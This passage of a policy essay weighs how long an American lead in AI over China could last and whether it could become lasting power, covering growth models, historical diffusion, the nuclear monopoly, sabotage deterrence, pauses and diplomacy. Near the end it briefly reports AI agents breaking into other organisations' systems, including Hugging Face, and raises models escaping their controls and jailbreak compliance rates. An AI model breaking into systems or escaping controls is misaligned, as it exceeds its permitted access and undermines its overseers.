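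The simulations also give every advantage to the same bloc. Sytsma draws the head starts in technology, deployment and hardware from ranges that begin at zero, so the leader is never behind in any of them. In reality, the US could be ahead in technology while China was ahead in deployment. With the development flywheel's values and enough hardware on both sides, the bloc that is ahead when technology and deployment are added together eventually wins in both. If the US led by 0.3 in technology and China led by 0.5 in deployment, China would take the lead in technology after about nine months.

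That example uses an extreme value of β, and a chip shortage would keep China from deploying so much AI. But the summary draws a similar conclusion from the model, that China's capacity to deploy AI and build infrastructure at scale could give it an advantage without the best models, and that export controls aimed at frontier models may be necessary but not enough.

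## Could a lead in AI models become lasting national power before it closes?

A lead in models has lasting effects only if the leader uses it before it closes. In Sytsma's simulations, a 100-fold income gap took about ten years to develop even with an intelligence explosion, but Chinese models trailed American ones by only four to eight months in 2026. The leader would need a much faster way to turn better models into power, or would need to use them to do something the follower could not undo after catching up.

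Estimates of how long it takes to turn a lead in AI models into national power range from weeks to decades. Much of the disagreement comes from people estimating different things. An army can quickly load better software onto equipment it already has, but rebuilding an army or an economy around a new technology takes far longer.

### The case that power follows quickly

Anthropic argues that when a new model is capable of autonomous targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating drone swarms, the government that controls it can deploy that ability in "weeks, not years". In the company's hopeful scenario for 2028, American models gain abilities that year that China doesn't get until 2029 or 2030. If both claims were true, the US would have plenty of time to use each new ability before China had it.

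Jeffrey Ding, in his newsletter ChinAI, traces the "weeks" to a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to about that length. He replies that people have exaggerated AI's role in the drones used there, and that many problems remain before armies can use AI drones on a large scale. The Ukrainian example is good evidence of how fast a country can improve weapons it already builds and uses every day, but much weaker evidence of how fast a peacetime army could adopt a new kind of weapon.

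In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress decades of military research into a few years. He imagines robot factories producing millions of interceptors and billions of drones, and thinks a lead of a couple of years would let a country destroy its rival's nuclear forces before they could be used. In his account, better sensors would find the quietest submarines, tiny drones would sabotage missiles, and missile defences would stop any missiles that were still launched. He adds that if progress were fast enough, the first superintelligent systems might be decisive before anyone had deployed them widely, because they could shut down an enemy's forces by hacking.

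Only the hacking could plausibly happen within months of a model's arrival. The sensors, drones and interceptors have to be made in factories, and Aschenbrenner's timetable for them depends on robots that can build more factories.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote several of Forethought's papers on intelligence explosions, asks in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* whether the country that leads in AI could become dominant without using weapons, by growing until it produced more than 99% of the world's output. He calls the piece speculative.

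Economies have recently doubled in size about every 30 years. If two countries both grow at that rate, the larger one stays larger by the same multiple. Davidson argues that this would change once AI and robots could do all work. An economy could then use its output to make more workers, who would produce more output, and growth would keep getting faster. (He notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth this much.) He illustrates the idea with the equation

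Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate in this equation is k times current output, so an economy twice the size grows twice as fast.

Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of world output and everyone else has 40%. The leading bloc initially grows at 30% a year and the others at 20%, and each side's growth rate rises in proportion to its own output. After three years the leading bloc's output has risen tenfold and the others' two and a half times, so the leader has 86% of the total, and less than four months later it has 98%.

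The lag in time stays constant, however, as it does for the second car in Kokotajlo's comparison. In this example, the others reach each level of output 20 months after the leader. The equation also has output reaching infinity within a few years, which is impossible. When the leader reaches whatever limits exist, the others will start to catch up. Davidson accepts this, and says even a 90% share would be temporary unless the leader did something else to keep it.

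The US produces only about a quarter of the world's output. If the other countries traded freely with each other, they would be the larger economy and would outgrow the US, so Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half to begin with. The US and its allies already have that much between them. He thinks the US could also get there alone, if leading in AI did as much for it as the Industrial Revolution did for Britain. He says Britain's share of world output rose eightfold, and that a similar rise would give the US about 70%. (Eight times a quarter would be 200%, so the comparison works only if American output rises eightfold relative to everyone else's.)

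Britain had generations to do this, but the US would have only as long as its lead lasted. To go from a quarter of world output to half, the US would have to triple its output relative to everyone else's. Davidson estimates that soon after AI can do all work, the stock of machines and factories would double about once a year. If US output grew at that rate and the rest of the world's did not grow, tripling would take 19 months. That is within the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for, but more than twice the longest lag measured in 2026. The 19 months would start only once robots could do physical work, which could be well after the models arrived.

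No country makes everything it needs, so cutting economic ties with other countries would also be expensive. The US, for example, would have to rediscover what ASML knows about making chipmaking machines. Davidson thinks a country might accept the loss, since the largest economy would keep its rank even if every economy shrank by two-thirds. The country could also cut its ties gradually, or threaten to cut them to get better trade terms.

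Davidson is less sure about imitation. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the US, and American AI companies could earn a great deal by selling their systems to the owners and managers of those factories. In his example, workers in Germany use instructions from American AI to build robots with the machines they already have. If several American companies compete for the business, German companies may keep most of the profit, and the next generation of robots will also come from Germany. The US government could prevent this only by blocking sales that would make Americans richer. Davidson thinks it more likely that the US and its allies would trade among themselves and exclude authoritarian countries, as they partly do already with chips.

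A commenter on the LessWrong version of the piece thinks imitation would become harder as an intelligence explosion went on, because AI systems would hold the important secrets and a foreign spy would have no human insider to recruit. That may be right about research secrets, but a rival could still buy a robot and take it apart. The commenter also thinks a head start of years would definitely let even a small country outgrow the rest of the world, and that months might be enough, provided nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

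### Why electricity took so long

Historical evidence gives much longer timescales. Ding has studied how three industrial revolutions affected the balance of power, from Britain's rise to Japan's challenge to American leadership in the information age. He thinks AI is a general-purpose technology like steam, electricity and computers, meaning that it keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and brings its full benefits only when other things change to fit it.

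Replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor, for example, saved little energy. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and reorganised the factory. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and 55% in 1919. The full effect on productivity came only in the 1920s, about half a century after the first industrial dynamos.

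Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, found similar delays in the armed forces. The table gives some of their dates.

| Use of electricity | Introduced | First used in war | Widely adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio on warships | 1900 (Britain) | 1904–05 | 1914 (Britain, with gaps) |
| Radio in aircraft | 1916–18 | First World War, with poor results | 1938 (Germany) |
| Electric firing of naval guns | Early 1870s (Britain) | First World War | 1914 (half of Britain's battle fleet) |

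The equipment was only part of the difficulty. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to adopt it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. People were also bad at guessing which uses would matter. Many expected electric death rays. Bradley Fiske, a naval officer who invented many electrical devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Most of the gains came from communications, searchlights, gun control and the mass production of ordinary weapons.

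Ding and Dafoe say that if AI follows the same timetable, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s. In that case, a lead of a year or two in models would close long before it could matter much.

Slow adoption does not make countries equal, though. Ding and Dafoe disagree with scholars who expect general-purpose technologies to spread quickly and narrow military gaps. Russia was the first country to jam enemy radio in battle, in 1904. Ten years later, at the Battle of Tannenberg, it lacked the equipment and trained people to send its orders securely. The Germans listened in and took 100,000 prisoners. Russia had kept up much better with submarines, which need a narrower set of skills, so Ding and Dafoe blame the radio failure more on its weak electrical industry than on its general backwardness.

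One comparison between two countries cannot establish a general rule, as they acknowledge. But if they are right, an advantage in using AI could last for decades, even if the two sides' best models were only months apart. It would come from engineers, companies and institutions that are good at putting AI to work, and having the best models would be neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

### Would AI speed up its own adoption?

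A reader who commented on Ding's 2026 reply to Anthropic admired his book but thought he was wrong to dismiss, "one sentence aside", the possibility of recursive self-improvement. Unlike electricity, AI might be able to redesign a factory and train an electrician.

Ding grants that AI could differ from earlier technologies if it speeds up its own development and spread. He describes an experiment in which three OpenAI engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and they had to shift their own work to designing tasks and checks for it. He asks how long similar changes would take across a whole economy or army.

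The example shows that people had to reorganise their work around AI that still needed supervision. But the dispute is about later systems that might need much less supervision, and a better model could make the Friday clean-up unnecessary. Ding's historical evidence is stronger for delays that aren't caused by a shortage of skilled thought, such as those caused by the working life of a warship, a legal approval or an officer's reluctance to give up authority.

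Amdahl's law shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose an army would need 40 years to adopt a technology fully, and AI could do half of the necessary work 20 times as fast. Adoption would still take 21 years. If AI could do 90% of the work 20 times as fast, adoption would take just under six years. Even then, a two-year lead would end before the leader had finished adopting the technology, although the most useful changes might come first.

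The timing also affects whether chip controls are worth imposing. Ding argues that if AI takes ten years or more to change the balance of power, it matters more that the controls push China to develop its own advanced chips.

### How large would the lead have to be?

The speed of progress also determines how much better the leader's systems are when it uses them. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. People who favour racing seem to assume that AI at some level gives its owner a decisive advantage over anyone with weaker AI, even AI just one level lower. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this advantage may instead require a wide gap, such as level 30 against level 15.

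If the lag is eight months and a new level arrives every two months, the follower is only four levels behind. For the follower to be 15 levels behind, the leader would have to reach a new level about every 16 days. The levels are hypothetical, but they help explain why Aschenbrenner, who expects progress to be that fast during an intelligence explosion, believes a lead of a few months could be enough.

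Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call it an open question whether anyone could get so far ahead. They accept that AI systems which keep finding better algorithms might produce such a gap. But a follower could close much of the gap at once by stealing the leader's model. They cite a five-level security scale on which a company at level 5 can keep out the most capable governments. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and could not reach level 4 or 5 with a few months of quick fixes.

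### Can Chinese industry make up for weaker models?

Amodei himself thinks China could turn AI equal to America's into a commanding lead. If he is right, the US needs better models just to stay level with China, and a small lead might only offset China's other strengths. He does not say how much better the models would have to be.

The answer depends on how fast AI improves weapons. Suppose that China can build four times as many drones as the US, and that American drones have to be four times as effective to compensate. If better AI doubles a drone's effectiveness every year, the US needs a two-year lead to break even. If effectiveness doubles every four months, an eight-month lead is enough. But China's advantage in numbers may matter more than this assumes. In a simple model of combat by the engineer Frederick Lanchester, in which every weapon can fire at any enemy, a force's strength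 rises with the square of its size. American drones would then have to be 16 times as effective, and the necessary lead would double to four years in the slower case and 16 months in the faster one.

These figures are invented, and software could not keep doubling the same drone's effectiveness for long. Industry also helps much more in some fields than in others. For example, a country cannot make up for weaker hacking tools by building more ships.

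Ding doubts that China is as good at using technology as Amodei assumes. He argued in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024) that people judge China's rise too much by its inventions. He wrote in *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024) that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt digital factories, industrial robots, smart sensors and important industrial software. He compared China with the Soviet Union of the 1960s, which was also better at inventing technology than at spreading it. In his reply to Anthropic, he adds that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, and that China's armed forces share technology, facilities and staff with civilian industry less efficiently than America's do.

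Colin Kahl, a political scientist at Stanford and a former Pentagon official, expects China to do better in this area. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he argues that the most likely outcome is an "asymmetric" bipolar world. The US would keep its lead in advanced models and the services built on them, while China would gain ground in selling cheaper AI abroad and putting AI into machines, factories and infrastructure. He thinks Washington's decision in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to approved Chinese customers made this more likely. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five separate races, including those to bring AI into national security organisations and into the economy.

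Ding's evidence is mostly about the average business, which could be slow to adopt software even if the best manufacturers are not. A country with a huge industrial base can also have many automated factories despite a low adoption rate, and for military production the total may matter more than the rate. But Ding can point to actual adoption, while Kahl's view is a forecast.

China's shortage of chips limits how far its industry can offset an American lead in AI. Kahl says American companies control about 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10%. At that ratio, the US could run about seven times as many copies of its models, even if China's were equally good. Amodei's warning about Chinese industry assumed that China had both millions of chips and equal AI. If it had neither, its factories might still produce more weapons, but it would have fewer AI systems to design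 them, plan their use and find flaws in enemy weapons.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The US has had a monopoly on a revolutionary weapon before. It tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped one on Hiroshima three weeks later. The monopoly lasted just over four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949. That is about six times as long as the longest AI lag measured in 2026.

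The bomb helped end the war with Japan. It also let the US send most of its soldiers home while reassuring Western Europe, where the Soviet army was much larger. But it did not get the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe, prevent the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1948, or stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin the same year. The US broke the blockade by flying in food and coal.

To make its monopoly permanent, the US would have had to stop the Soviet programme by agreement or by force. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy, under which it would eventually give up its bombs. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the US would have kept its bombs until the system was working. Some Americans favoured an attack, or the threat of one, but President Truman's government did not adopt the idea. The US had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later, and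 could not be sure that using them would keep the Soviet army out of Western Europe. Killing huge numbers of people in a recent ally was also very hard to justify.

Meanwhile, spies were shortening the American nuclear monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the bomb, passed details of its design to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki. American intelligence had thought a Soviet test was most likely in 1953, but it came earlier, so a government that planned to use its lead gradually would have overestimated how long it had.

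The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, quotes the writer Dan Wang, who doubts that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage and points out that the US could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. The history supports him on one point, that a government that gets a decisive weapon first will not necessarily use it to stop others from getting one.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. An atomic bomb could not help design the next one, whereas AI may speed up AI research. The Soviet Union also needed only a few bombs to make attacking it very dangerous, even though the US had many more. Nobody knows whether having last year's AI would protect a country in the same way. China already has hundreds of nuclear warheads, so an American government that wanted to use force to preserve its lead would face a risk of nuclear retaliation that Truman's did not face before 1949.

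The US bombed Hiroshima three weeks after the first nuclear test, which also shows that Anthropic's "weeks" are sometimes realistic. It could act that quickly because it had already modified its bombers and trained their crews. Ding and Dafoe would not count this against their theory, because they regard nuclear weapons as having a narrow range of uses. A new AI ability could spread as quickly if it fitted into existing equipment and organisations.

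### What the head start with Mythos Preview bought

Hacking is such an ability, and the restricted release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a small test of a head start in it. Working with the model, the Firefox team made almost 20 times as many security fixes in its record month as in an average month of 2025. Anthropic quotes a Chinese security analyst who wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had suddenly mounted an automatic Gatling gun.

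Each repaired flaw stays repaired after rivals have an equally good model, so part of the benefit outlasts the lead. But the repairs did not give the US power over China, because Firefox users in China get them too. Firefox also has an expert security team and can update its users' browsers automatically, whereas a power company with old equipment might need nine months to replace it. If a hostile government had an equivalent model after six months, the company would be exposed for three months despite the head start.

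Ding accepts that the model was a wake-up call, but he notes that many of Mozilla's systems were already relatively well protected. He doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders. If he is right, the first country to have such a model gains less from it as a weapon.

Mythos Preview's head start within the US was short, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which also showed a large gain in hacking ability, in the same month. But in the July tests, three months after Mythos Preview appeared, the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were still worse at hacking than the American models released in April. Epoch AI's October estimate of the lag would put GLM-5.3 close to those American models.

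Those tests don't show exactly when a Chinese model first matched Mythos Preview, but they suggest that defenders had more than three months, and perhaps six or longer. Anthropic's restriction on access may have extended that time by making distillation harder.

A government that used such a model to attack would have a similar amount of time. It could break into a rival's networks and leave hidden ways back in. Once the rival had an equally good model, it could search for those hidden ways in and fix the flaws that had allowed the attack. The advantage would last longer only if the attacker had already stolen something valuable or destroyed something that would take years to replace.

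### What would have to arrive during the lead

A new capability can have effects that outlast the lead only if it is usable before the follower catches up and its effects are hard to reverse afterwards. An AI system that could keep a rival's AI research from advancing would meet both conditions, because it would lengthen the lead. But it would have to break into networks that a government was defending as well as it could, and stay there while the rival repaired the damage and perhaps rebuilt its data centres without any outside connection. The leader would also have to deal with the rival's response to the attack.

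The ability to disarm a nuclear power would also change what the leader could demand, but it would have to be almost perfect. Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which the defenders reportedly stopped 99%. If the missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the 1% that got through could have destroyed three cities. The leader would also have to build the sensors and interceptors during its lead and test them well enough to trust them.

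Davidson's example of a permanent gain is claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that used a temporary lead to claim most of the rest would have resources that its rivals could not obtain by copying its technology. He is unsure whether a country with 60% of the world's output could take much more than 60% of those resources. The country would also need an enormous industry to collect them, which no model could provide within a few months.

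Much therefore depends on how soon AI could run factories and robots that build more of themselves, and how quickly these could multiply. The table shows how many times larger the leader's stock of them would be than the follower's if both started with the same amount but the follower started later.

| Time for robots and factories to double | Leader's advantage after an 8-month head start | After a 24-month head start |
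|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.6 times | 4 times |
| 3 months | 6 times | 256 times |
| 1 month | 256 times | 17 million times |

If China started with twice as much industry as the US, the US advantage would be half as large. With Davidson's doubling time of about a year, the US would need a full year's head start to match China, so eight months would leave it behind. If robots and factories doubled every month, a five-week head start would put the US ahead.

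## How would rivals' reactions and the leader's own choices change the length of a lead?

If one country's lead could become permanent, other countries would have a reason to stop it early. The calculations so far mostly assume that the follower copies models, gathers chips or builds factories, while the leader goes as fast as it can. But a follower could also attack the leader's data centres, and a leader could decide to slow down.

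Whether an attack is worth the risk depends partly on how long the follower expects to be behind. Suppose China's leaders think that sabotaging American AI would make American dominance ten percentage points less likely but carry a 2% risk of war. If they count war as a loss of 100 and permanent subordination as a loss of 50, sabotage reduces their expected loss from subordination by 5 and adds an expected loss of 2 from war. If they expect to be behind for only two years and count that as a loss of 5, the reduction is only 0.5, while the risk of war still adds 2. Convincing rivals that a lead will be permanent therefore makes an attack more likely.

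### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that great powers would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival achieve dominance. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that a state would begin by spying on the rival project. It could then sabotage the project secretly, for example by getting an insider to tamper with the training data so that the finished model works badly. If that failed, it could openly hack the systems that power or cool the data centres, then attack the data centres physically, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

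*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later defence of the idea, quotes Amodei's sentence about turning a temporary lead into a durable one. Its argument works even if Amodei is wrong. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most frontier companies are planning for AI to take over AI research, and that a government cannot base its security on the hope that this will have little effect.

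States have sabotaged each other's weapons programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. Neither target had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but the US and China both do.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy doubt that the threat would work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but they point out that AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. A rival may not be able to see those steps or tell how dangerous the latest model is.

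Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at the point where a huge fleet of fully autonomous AI systems designs the next generation. They cite projections that getting from there to superintelligence would take months or years, which would give rivals time to act. They also think a vague red line can still deter. For example, the US has never specified exactly how damaging a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that threshold.

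Automated research is harder to recognise from outside than a blackout, because a company can use the same chips to run agents for customers or for its own research. The red line also excludes research in which AI only assists people. Anthropic said that Claude led about a quarter of its research and development in August 2026 and did none of it with full autonomy. A leader could therefore gain a good deal from AI-assisted research before it crossed the red line.

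Wildeford and Delaney also note that a country could spread its training over many sites, hide its data centres underground or rebuild them after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too large and produce too much heat to bury easily, and that protecting them would take time and money away from research. This reply is fairly strong for the next few years. A leader that spent two years moving underground might be safer from missiles, but the move could shorten its lead by more than an attack would have.

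An attacker also risks retaliation. In 2018 the US said that it might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and Wildeford and Delaney suggest that China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the sabotage need not be traceable, since it can disable a project even if no one knows who did it. But they also want early, limited attacks to warn the leader that it has gone too far, and an attacker that hides its role cannot easily send that warning.

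The political scientist Erica Lonergan is more dismissive. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), she treats the theory as an example of the hype about how AI will affect deterrence.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the US alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it will act, and if it acts, a 60% chance that the US will back down. Multiplying these gives about 25%, which he describes as the chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, slows AI development by at least six months.

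Delaney counts China as having acted only if its attacks delay American AI by at least six months. His first two estimates therefore imply a 42% chance of such a delay, rather than 25%. The 25% is the chance that the delay happens and the US also gives way. All three estimates are personal judgements. If Chinese laboratories carried on at their usual speed, a six-month delay would wipe out most or all of the American lead. If China agreed to slow down as well, which Delaney thinks would make the US more willing to settle, China's lag might stay about the same.

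Delaney lists China's ability to catch up in other ways among the reasons to doubt that it would attack. A reader who defended the theory under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that stealing a model's weights should itself count as an attack of this kind, since it narrows the gap. If a leader stops smuggling, distillation and theft to make its lead last, sabotage becomes one of the few options its rival has left. Russia is already closer to that position than China is, because it has no comparable AI industry. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country like that might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models.

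### What else could China do?

China could put more of its chips behind one laboratory. By the formula from the discussion of chips, doubling a laboratory's compute relative to the leader's would cut its lag by four to six months, which is roughly the current lag. Pooling would be slower in practice, because the chips are of different makes, in different places and often in use by customers. It would also reduce competition between Chinese laboratories, and a single national project would be an easier target for American sabotage. The US could respond by pooling its own chips.

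A second option for China is to build up its domestic chip industry faster, which Ding thinks American controls encourage. He warns that the controls may also lead other suppliers to reorganise their production to avoid future controls. Anthropic answers that Beijing began its main chip programmes years before the controls and still cannot match American and allied technology. Those early programmes show that China already wanted its own chips, but the controls may still have made it try harder. Extra Chinese factories in the 2030s would come too late to shorten a lead that mattered only in 2028, but they could end one expected to last for decades.

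China can also restrict its exports. When the two governments met in September 2026, the US was still trying to restore Chinese shipments of rare earths and other critical minerals, according to InfoCom's Greek report on the summit, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Rare earths go into magnets, motors and electronics, so a shortage would slow the production of robots and weapons more than it would slow the training of a model on chips a company already has.

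Taiwan is the most dangerous place for a rival to apply pressure, because its factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. A blockade would stop most new chips from reaching American companies, but they would keep the chips they had, several times as many as China has. Chinese laboratories that depend on smuggled or rented American chips would lose their future supply too. At first, a blockade would mainly freeze the American advantage in chips. China would narrow the gap only as its own factories made more chips, which could take years.

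A war over Taiwan could also weaken the restraint on other attacks. Delaney thinks strikes on AI infrastructure in the US would seem less outlandish once fighting had started.

### Spending a lead on safety

A leader can also shorten its lead voluntarily. Amodei imagined six months of safety work, which would use up a quarter of a two-year lead but most or all of the lead measured in 2026.

A pause shortens the leader's lead by less if the follower depends on copying. Suppose half of Chinese laboratories' progress comes from learning from new American models. If American companies stopped for six months, Chinese laboratories would soon run out of new models to learn from, and they might gain only three months. So if Chinese laboratories depend heavily on American models, as Anthropic claims, an American pause would shorten the lead by less than it seems. If they make most of their progress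 themselves, as Lambert suggests, the lead would shrink by nearly the full length of the pause.

The timing of the leader's stop to work on safety also matters. Some supporters of racing argue that researchers need very capable models to learn how to make such models safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this argument before criticising the case for racing. If it is right, a month of safety work on next year's model is more useful than a month on today's, and the leader should wait to stop until it has the models it is worried about. But nobody knows in advance which model will be the first dangerous one, so a company that waits might train it before deciding to stop.

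Anthropic argues that a close race with China makes such caution less likely, because companies will feel pressure to release models without enough testing and governments may be reluctant to regulate them. It also says that Chinese laboratories are less careful. It cites a CAISI test in which a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This is a reason not to let China take the lead during an American pause, but Anthropic would benefit commercially if China fell further behind.

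*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), a mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, supports part of Anthropic's argument. In the model, several teams race to build a powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The teams' enmity toward each other, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

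Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. A safe victory of its own is worth 1 to it, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, so cutting corners pays only if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore choose any safety level up to

s = Δ/e

without tempting the second team to overtake it. (Once Δ is as large as e, the leader can be completely safe.) The table gives the resulting chance of disaster.

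| Leader's advantage, Δ | Enmity of 0.5 | Enmity of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |

In a very simple model of the race, a larger lead makes the race safer and greater hostility makes it more dangerous. If chip controls doubled both the American lead and the hostility between the two countries, the two effects would cancel out. In the model, the teams choose only once and the leader always uses its advantage for safety. A real leader could use it to go faster or earn more money instead.

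In a footnote to his reply to Anthropic, Ding quotes another result from the same model to question whether a large American lead would be safer. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams makes the race more dangerous if capability matters little compared with cutting corners, and safer if capability matters a lot. But this result is about the number of teams, not the size of the lead. The effect of hostility is the stronger objection to Anthropic in this model.

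### Pauses in 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it changed that policy, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change follows Amodei's reasoning that only a leader with time to spare can stop. But if two companies are level and both follow this rule, neither will pause, even if both would prefer to.

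In June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that this came three days after the company confidentially filed to sell shares to the public and five days before it released Fable 5. The timing is a reason to question Anthropic's motives, but it doesn't show whether a pause would work.

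The researchers at Fudan, in Shanghai, have more substantial doubts about whether compliance could be checked. Companies can train models inside private data centres, and outsiders can hardly see improvements in algorithms. AI could also advance by several generations while governments negotiated. Anthropic itself accepts that checking would be harder than it was for nuclear weapons. It says a pause by one company would achieve much less than a pause by well-resourced laboratories in several countries on the same terms.

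Later that summer, after their models had broken into other organisations' systems, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work anyway. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company halted one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run for longer, restarting that run on 28 August. Anthropic suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks. In late September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

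OpenAI and Anthropic were close competitors, so a company does not always need a large lead to pause. A model that escapes its controls endangers the company that made it, which gives that company a reason to pause regardless of what its rivals do. It has less reason to pause over dangers that would fall mostly on other people.

A two-week halt uses up only a small part of a four-to-eight-month lag. An open-ended halt could use up far more, since these decisions by American companies did not restrict Chinese laboratories. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a new model. That need not shorten a research lead if the company can still use the model internally.

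In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for the industry to slow down enough to gain an extra year or two. It proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own, and OpenAI promised to match it. Evaluators may find reasons to slow down, but their presence alone does not slow development.

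The "year or two" is longer than China's lag. If only American companies slowed down by that much, China would probably catch up before the slowdown ended, unless its laboratories depended almost completely on copying American ones. Amodei's plan therefore requires either China's agreement or a much longer lead before the slowdown begins. He wants tighter chip controls partly to secure that lead.

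### Would a larger lead make an agreement easier?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how supporters of racing see the choice. Each country scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. On these scores, racing is the better choice whatever the other country does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject these scores because racing increases the risk of catastrophes that would also harm the winner. If those risks reduced the score for racing alone from 4 to 2.5, for example, each country would do best to hold back if it expected the other to hold back, and to race if it expected the other to race. An agreement would then depend mainly on whether each side could check what the other was doing.

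Anthropic thinks the US can best engage China on safety from a position of strength. Aschenbrenner takes the idea further in passages that Amadori and colleagues quote. Once it is clear that the US will win decisively, he would have it offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, in exchange for China accepting limits on AI. He thinks China would have no choice but to negotiate.

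Delaney wants the offer partly to prevent a last-ditch attack on American AI, but China would have the strongest reason to attack at the moment when an American victory becomes certain. China would also have to trust a promise that the US would soon be strong enough to break. As a possible safeguard, Delaney considers training American AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build systems without that rule. He doubts that the US would accept such a firm constraint.

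A larger US lead also changes how willing each country would be to agree to limits. China would be far behind and would gain a lot if both sides slowed down, so it should be more willing to accept them. The US would be giving up more, and Wildeford and Delaney suggest that it might not want to abandon a chance of dominance.

The talks that began in 2026 are some evidence that a large lead isn't necessary. American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade negotiations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports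 that Beijing also announced talks on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

The planned US-China channel for reporting AI incidents could matter for deterrence, because a government might mistake an accident for an attack. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. If they had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, Beijing might have concluded that Washington had ordered it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. The September announcement settled neither issue and, as InfoCom noted, gave no start date for the channel.

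On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying the dialogue had begun. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. He did not mention any limit on how fast either side could develop AI, so the talks had no direct effect on the length of the lead.

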